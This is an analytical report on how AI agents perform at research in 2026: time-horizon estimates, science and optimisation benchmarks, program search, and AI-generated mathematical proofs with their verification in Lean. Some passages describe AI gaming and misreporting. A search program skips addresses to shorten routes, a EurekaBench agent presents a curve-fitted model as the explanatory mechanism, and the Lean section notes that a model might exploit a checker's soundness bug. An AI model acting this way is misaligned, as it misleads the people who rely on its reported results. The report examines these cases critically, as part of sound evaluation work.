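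Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

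Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder, so the graph probably overstates how much the models improved in those two years. Growth since then has been in the range where longer tasks are harder, so it is not overstated for the same reason.

### Benchmarks built from people's own work

While METR wrote or chose its tasks to measure AI systems, other benchmarks start from work that somebody needed to do. Terminal-Bench-Science, led by researchers at Stanford University, consists of 70 tasks that scientists contributed from their own research, such as calibrating sensors, reconstructing images, fitting models and proving theorems. Each task has its own tests, which grade the analysis, simulation, data file or other output that the agent produces.

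At the launch in August 2026, each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30.0% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 in 21.4%. The gap between second and third place is two attempts out of 210, which is too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 succeeded almost three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same series, which scored 10.5%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

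FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a software project's maintainers would merge an AI-written change. A change can pass every test and still fail this standard, for example because it duplicates existing code or would be hard for others to modify. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Work that falls short of that standard can still be useful, but somebody has to finish or redo it.

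### Why a day-long horizon can go with a low score

Part of the explanation is how the benchmarks choose their tasks. Scientists proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science, and only 70 passed review. Reviewers required each task to be hard for AI agents and rejected those that the leading systems already did easily.

Removing the tasks that an agent always solves can halve its score. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks of some length, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did. Its average is 50%. If reviewers remove every task that it always solves, its average falls to 25%, even though neither the task length nor the agent has changed. A low score at the launch of such a benchmark is therefore partly a result of its design, and the improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the score itself.

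Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because horizons also vary between kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 27-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes in such work. No one has published a comparable ratio for calibrating a sensor or analysing a brain scan, but there is little reason to expect horizons for those tasks to match those for software.

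How long a task takes a person also depends on what they already know. METR's tasks contain everything needed to do them, so the human times are those of a capable newcomer. Someone who has worked on a project for years may need twenty minutes for a change that would take a new hire a day. An agent that makes this change is credited with a day-long task, even though it saves the experienced person only twenty minutes.

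METR mostly accepts the criticism that its tasks are too tidy. It describes them as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. In its own experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Tidy tasks do make a fair comparison possible, since the person and the agent start with the same information and face the same test. Messier tasks would be more realistic, but they would make it harder to tell whether an agent had failed at the work or had lacked information that the person had.

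METR's stronger reply is that horizons grew exponentially or faster in every domain it examined in 2025, including those where they were very short. The tidiness of benchmark tasks might therefore make the estimated horizons too long without making the growth rate wrong. But METR acknowledged at the time that it did not know whether horizons on benchmarks and real work differed by a constant factor or grew at different rates.

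Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If a factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, which would delay the forecasts rather than refute them.

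Naam argues that the gap is instead growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, the graph will become a steadily worse guide to real work. But the evidence so far covers only four months, and Naam estimates the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index rather than using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

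## Do agents beat experts when the aim is a better score?

A time horizon counts a task as either finished or unfinished, but many research problems have no such end point. A forecast could always be more accurate and a program could always run faster, so researchers compete for a better score. Agents are now very good at this kind of work. In November 2026, the best of them beat established expert methods on more than four-fifths of the problems in one large benchmark. Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to measure.

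### How a search over programs works

A program search such as AlphaEvolve (2025) repeatedly varies the best programs found so far and scores the new versions. A person supplies the evaluator, the instructions and a first program, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes.

Suppose someone wants a program that plans short delivery routes. The evaluator runs each program on 50 lists of addresses and calculates the average route length.

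1. The first program visits the addresses in the order of the list. Its routes average 94 km.
2. The model reads the program and its score, and proposes always driving to the nearest address not yet visited. The evaluator runs this version and reports 71 km, so the search keeps it.
3. The model writes several variations on the new version. One reverses a stretch of the route whenever that makes it shorter, and averages 63 km. The search keeps it and drops another that averages 80 km.
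4. A further variation averages 52 km because it leaves out the most distant addresses. The evaluator rejects it, provided that whoever wrote the evaluator thought to check that every address gets a visit.
5. The cycle continues until the time or money runs out.

A search that kept only the best program would often get stuck. For example, dividing the town into districts first might eventually work better than the nearest-address rule, but it could score worse until several more changes were made. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a varied population of programs. It can evolve several groups separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

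Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), described in a 2026 *Nature* paper, arranges its search as a tree. Each change to a program starts a new branch, so the system can return to an older version when a newer branch stops improving.

When a search scores many versions on the same data, the winner may look like an improvement only because of luck. Even if 100 versions are equally good, some will score higher by chance, and the search will pick the highest. To rule this out, researchers have to score the winner again on test cases the search has never used.

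### Improvements that people have used

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses of AlphaEvolve: scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication on chips, designing hardware circuits and improving compiler-generated code. Google reported that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That gain is worth a lot at the scale of Google's data centres, though it would hardly matter to most organisations.

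In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method requires. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also describes researchers using the system to establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. Here the search produced something that people could build into a theorem, which is more valuable than a slightly higher score.

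These searches ran on their own, but people did a good deal of the work before and between them. Much of the judgment went into the evaluator, which scores solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until it guided the system towards valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw what the system produced.

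ERA drew more heavily on existing research. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, report that ERA reached expert level when it explored and combined complex ideas from outside sources. It produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other tasks included predicting zebrafish neuron activity and calculating difficult integrals.

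The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent on September 3, 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude 16 days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

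Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual estimate for the best general factoring method. Faster software and spare hardware can cover that difference without new mathematics. The result still matters because, according to Weis, many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors. But the factors don't show how often a person redirected the agent, so the result is better evidence of the agent's usefulness than of its autonomy.

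### How often agents beat the expert method

A benchmark can give a success rate because it reports failures as well as successes. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) presents 100 open-ended problems from 23 domains in five broad areas of science. All come from active research, and experts in each field reviewed them individually. An agent receives a working starter solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. REE then scores the result on a common scale against an established expert solution under comparable conditions.

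Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both were ahead within two hours on average, and their wins covered all five areas. The other two agents did less well. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports 67 wins for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7. The agents could test their programs on development data as they worked, but a separate set of hidden cases decided the final score, which guards against false improvements from choosing the luckiest of many versions.

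Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution by more than five points on 72 problems and by a smaller margin on 14. Each agent tried each problem only once, so some of those 14 narrower wins might go the other way in a second run. In another benchmark, *Unsatz* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same problems again, and the outcome matched the first attempt only 78% of the time. The 86% figure is more reliable than any single win because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total.

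The gap between the top two agents is too small to rank them. Even if Opus 5.5 won every problem that GPT-6.1 Sol won and five more, one of two equally good agents would win all five of those extra problems about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5).

When agents "beat the experts" in REE, they outscore an existing method. Nobody gave that method's inventors the starter program, the development data and 12 hours to raise this particular score, and they may also have wanted a method that was simple or worked on many kinds of data. An expert with the same materials and a day to spare might improve on the established solution too. Still, REE shows that agents can often find such improvements without an expert, in a couple of hours, across many fields, which would be valuable even if every one of the experts could have done the same.

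It is also a big change from early 2025, when *MLRC-Bench* tested agents on seven machine-learning research competitions and found that the best one closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry. The problems differ too much to calculate a rate of progress from the two results, but the older one is no longer a useful guide to what agents can do.

Agents beat experts less often when they have no working solution to improve. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley deleted the code that implemented the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers. Agents had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks (58%), two versions of Gemini 4 on 26 each, and GPT-6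 Astra on 22. The missing starter solution probably explains part of the drop from REE's 86%, but the agents also had less than half the time and faced different problems.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with human-built systems for training and running language models. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, Opus 5.5 clearly beat the human baseline, scoring 12.77 against 14.17 on a measure of prediction error. In post-training, which then shapes the model's behaviour, no agent beat the human-built system, although the top three roughly matched it.

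In the part of that benchmark about serving a model to users, GPT-6.1 Sol's system earned $9.70 per hour of chip time, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used human-built system. But the time within which 90% of requests received the first piece of an answer rose from 12.0 seconds to 24.3. Opus 5.5's system earned $11.52 and cut that time to 0.48 seconds. Judged by revenue alone, both systems improved on SGLang, but many users would have found GPT-6.1 Sol's worse.

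### When agents have to choose the measure

REE's agents start with a measure of what counts as better. Researchers often have to find one that tracks what they care about, which can be much of the work. FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released on November 19, 2026, includes this step. Its 25 machine learning problems include training language models without backpropagation, the technique that nearly all neural networks use to learn from their errors.

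In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), each agent has 12 hours in a virtual laboratory with powerful graphics chips, scientific papers, datasets and tools for generating more data. It has no direct access to the final evaluation criteria, so it must design its own experiments, create its own measures of progress and judge how far to trust those measures before submitting a model or method.

None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 won none of its contests here, although it won most of those in REE, where it also had 12 hours.

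The missing score may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks also set different standards. FrontierML's high-performance level may be much harder to reach than an established expert solution, and training without backpropagation is more speculative than improving a working program. A cleaner test would give agents the same problem twice and change only what they know about the final evaluation. A small experiment within EurekaBench comes close to this.

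### Good predictions without an explanation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent that can predict a phenomenon has also found the mechanism behind it. The team worked with ten scientists to build 26 problems in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, computer science and chemistry. Each problem begins with an observation that scientists found puzzling. For example, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. The agent has four hours and up to 1,000 rounds of experiments, mostly in a simulator, to explain the observation.

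It then submits an explanation in words, a program that makes predictions and a log of its experiments. The grading has three parts:

- **Scientific constraints.** Two AI judges check whether the mechanism violates basic assumptions of the field.
- **Predictive accuracy.** The program makes predictions for data that the agent has not seen.
- **Scientific insight.** The judges answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in total, about what the mechanism can explain. One problem concerns Antarctic ice shelves, and its questions include why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

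A combined score is the share of the available prediction and insight points that a mechanism receives, or zero if it breaks any constraint. For comparison, Geng and colleagues graded the best explanations human scientists have reached so far.

| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insight | Combined score | Problems with a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 63.7% | 0 of 26 |
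| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 29.8% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 19.4% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 18.4% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 14.6% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 12.9% | 16 of 26 |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the human explanations did but scored far lower on insight. Their predictive accuracy was identical, but they differed by 13 points on insight, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that an agent has understood the phenomenon.

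Experts who read the logs found that an agent working on how worms search for food had adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until its model matched the target behaviour, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In the fusion problem, Fable 5.1 noticed that one of its results might be a numerical artefact but never tested this, although doing so required changing only one setting. The fusion expert rated its submission above the others they had reviewed and compared the work to that of a master's student.

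Geng and colleagues then changed what Fable 5.1 knew about the goal on two problems. Telling it that a good mechanism should also be useful for future research raised the insight part of its combined score by 10.0 percentage points on the neuroscience problem and 7.9 on the fusion problem. Showing it the insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points. The agent could evidently find some of the missing insight, but it didn't look for it until somebody described the target. The experiment covered only two problems and one agent, but it is better evidence on this point than the comparison between REE and FrontierML, because the problems stayed the same.

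The size of the human lead is less certain than its direction. The insight questions draw partly on what human scientists had already concluded, which favored the human explanations and meant that an agent would get no credit for an unexpected discovery. The scientists also had much longer than four hours. But the judges may have been too generous to the agents, because they could run extra experiments to see what followed from a submitted mechanism. When the judges had no simulator, Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of the insight credited to the agent depended on the judges' work.

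Agents do better at finding hidden laws when there is a definite answer. In *Unsatz*, they must work out what governs each of 80 "worlds" without being told what form the answer takes. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. More effort doesn't explain the gap, because two of the weaker agents used about as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many worlds. So the leading agents can discover a rule that nobody has described to them. EurekaBench adds the harder job of deciding what is worth learning about a real phenomenon. Writing a whole paper adds more difficulties. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) found that none of 135 papers by agents met all the conditions scientists had set.

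### Does recombining known methods count as innovation?

The best solutions in REE mostly adapted or combined established methods. ERA did well by merging ideas from the literature, and the RSA records came from adapting existing software. A sceptic could reasonably say that these systems are good at rearranging what people have invented, but that innovation requires more than that.

But people also make discoveries by recombining known methods, and the hard part can be seeing that a known method fits an unexpected problem. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of Sauer's replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, for Sauer, "could not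 be farther apart" both used this trick. Sauer knew where it came from and still called the solutions "deeply creative".

A field with 1,000 known methods has 499,500 possible pairs to combine, and researchers have seriously tried only a small fraction of them. Most pairs are useless, but an agent with a quick evaluator can test many of them to find one that works. Any combination that works becomes a method that later searches can use, so the supply of new combinations need not run out.

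A better objection is that adjusting a method until it suits one dataset can raise the score without teaching anyone anything, and the adjustments may be useless on the next dataset. An agent that doesn't know why its method works, as was often the case in EurekaBench, will also have trouble predicting where the method will fail. The gains in REE extended to hidden test cases of the same problem, but this doesn't show that the methods would help with a different one.

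First impressions of novelty are also unreliable. *SailSearch* (2026) cites a blinded comparison in which reviewers rated research ideas from language models as more novel than those from human experts. When experts carried out the ideas and reviewers judged the finished projects, that advantage shrank. A combination that looks original may have gone untried because it doesn't work very well.

This report counts a result as autonomous innovation if it is new, correct and useful, and no person made the decisive choices that led to it. Its ingredients can all be old, so a combination qualifies if it solves a problem better than any earlier method. Routine tuning mostly does not qualify, because it produces a better setting for an existing method. REE's published summary puts tailoring and combining in the same category, so its 86% is a rate of improvements, and the rate of innovations among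 them could be much lower. To tell which improvements are innovations, researchers would have to test each winning method on problems the agent never worked on and see whether others in the field choose to use it.

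## What have agents proved in mathematics and computer science, and with how much human help?

A search over programs can find a faster method, but only a proof can show that nothing faster exists. Between August and November 2026, AI systems proved or refuted some of the best-known open statements in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The amount of human help varied widely. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, while one proof about fluid flow took two mathematicians and several models most of a year.

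### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and outside force *f*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*  and  ∇ · *u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds the effects of pressure, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and any outside force. The second equation means the fluid neither compresses nor expands.

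The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out the motion. The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals (B). Under statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

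OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The strand shrinks as it speeds up, so the energy stays finite even though the speed grows without bound.

Allowing an outside force makes part of the problem easy, because one can take any incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define *f* as whatever makes the two sides balance. But that force will usually become infinite too, so the singularity has been put in by hand. The agents had to find a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

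### How 10,000 agents found it

OpenAI started the project on September 1, after its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, that was still in training. By OpenAI's account, the work went as follows:

1. Staff launched groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, staff suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others.
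2. Staff also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
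4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, staff switched the agents to it. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
5. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.
6. About 88 hours after the first launch, that group, which had roughly 10,000 agents, reached a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

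The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

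The run was not strictly autonomous, because people made several decisions between the assignment and the result. Moving the agents to Navier–Stokes and sharing ideas between groups may well have been decisive, but these are decisions a research manager makes. According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the mathematical ideas seem to have come from the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents "autonomous" and, in the same sentence, describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair. A model might have managed the project too, since Codex already collected the ideas, but OpenAI didn't test this.

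### Where did the method come from?

The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had worked together privately, without their employers' involvement, and proved that an Euler flow can blow up under a smooth outside force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge started from blowups with rough forces, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing. They used Claude and Codex to replace the rough forces with smooth ones. Progress was slow for most of a year. They got the Euler result on August 15 and verified it in Lean on August 22, before OpenAI's project began.

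Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was taking the smooth-force route to Navier–Stokes, and that a model would not arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. According to him, OpenAI staff at first said they had simply given the model the problem, but it emerged during a call that a team had worked on it, had tried easier problems first and had used an enormous amount of compute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and reports getting no answer. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

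OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports a firmer denial from OpenAI that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could have influenced the model. If true, the model could not have learned the pair's August breakthrough from those prompts. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and it credits the pair with solving the forced Euler problem first.

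The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone trying to disprove smoothness under the official rules is working on statement C or D, both of which allow a force, and OpenAI had assigned all four statements. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their ideas, which the agents could have found in their copy of the internet. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a September post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes a forced Navier–Stokes blowup as something experts now widely expected. OpenAI's Euler result needs no force, so it is stronger than the result it was supposedly copied from.

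The rumour was still valuable because a team that hears of a solution knows that one probably exists, which makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on looking for one. Other people's research therefore influenced OpenAI's choice of problem, even if none of their mathematics reached the model. Outsiders can't check whether any did, because they can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

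OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid with no outside force can break down. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Their Navier–Stokes blowup needs no outside force, as Tao (November 2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, and a computer can check versions of both proofs. AI also did much of this work. Two experts working with models went further than 10,000 agents had in September, though the experts had ten more weeks and probably better models.

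### How often does a model solve an open problem?

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve at similar cost.

OpenAI's next release, on October 6, included that number. It contained 722 manuscripts by the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, covering 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

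The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed.

For problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve, 6% is remarkably high. It is not a general success rate, because it depends on which problems OpenAI put on the list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The 9% also can't be used to calculate how many problems a model would solve with repeated attempts, because a model's failures tend to cluster on the same problems.

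The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens. If a failure cost about as much as a success, the whole list of problems cost $400,000 to $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

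A result that follows from one prompt, with no further human intervention, fits the definition of autonomous innovation much better than the Navier–Stokes run does. The main doubt is about the prompts, which OpenAI published for only ten results. A prompt can contain a useful hint, and for the other 362 problems readers have to rely on OpenAI's general description. At least one of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure. It was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. These zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced.

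Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the model's 372 results. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which takes an argument covering infinitely many cases.

The error rate is less certain than the hit rate. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. The withdrawals amount to only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure covers only the fatal errors found by then, and experts had barely started reading.

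Errors can also spread between papers. One manuscript addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it. With less famous problems, there is also a risk that somebody had already published the answer, as happened with GPT-5's "solutions" in 2025.

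A benchmark can avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the conditions in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and each has a formal statement in Lean. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

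### What a Lean check settles

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A small core program checks that each step of a new proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. People who trust that program don't have to read the proof, however long or ugly it is.

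They do have to read the statement. Suppose a model is asked to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version mistakenly covers only even numbers both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true of all of them, and Lean will correctly accept a very short proof. Real mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction may have a different meaning in Lean than in the paper.

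Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated code should be tested before anyone relies on it. The code may contain an extra assumption in place of a missing proof. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, and a model trained to satisfy a checker might find and exploit such a flaw. Running several independently written checkers makes this much less likely, because the same trick would have to work on all of them.

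About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Xena estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result. As of November 12, nobody had systematically run Xena's tests on the release.

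Checking the formal statement of a famous problem can be fairly easy. The October theorem about the zeta function has a 199-page proof, but Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A specialist can read that in a few minutes. Checking takes more work when a result depends on many new definitions, because a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

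### Four results in computer science

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. It has a Lean certificate, and human experts have read and understood it. This looks like strong evidence that a system can complete a long argument, though human guidance during the run, or many failed runs before it, would weaken that evidence.

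People did more of the work on 3SUM and shortest paths. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. Simple methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

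The new exponents have no obvious practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the saving would be less than 2% even if everything else were equal. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot be solved faster, and those arguments no longer work.

The Unique Games Conjecture also concerns limits, such as how well a fast method can divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's October proof had a Lean certificate before anyone understood it.

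The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, could not read the paper without AI help. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The Unique Games construction seems to be new even to an expert who knew the existing codes well, which counts against the objection that AI systems only recombine known methods. The October theorem about the zeta function fits that objection better, since its paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

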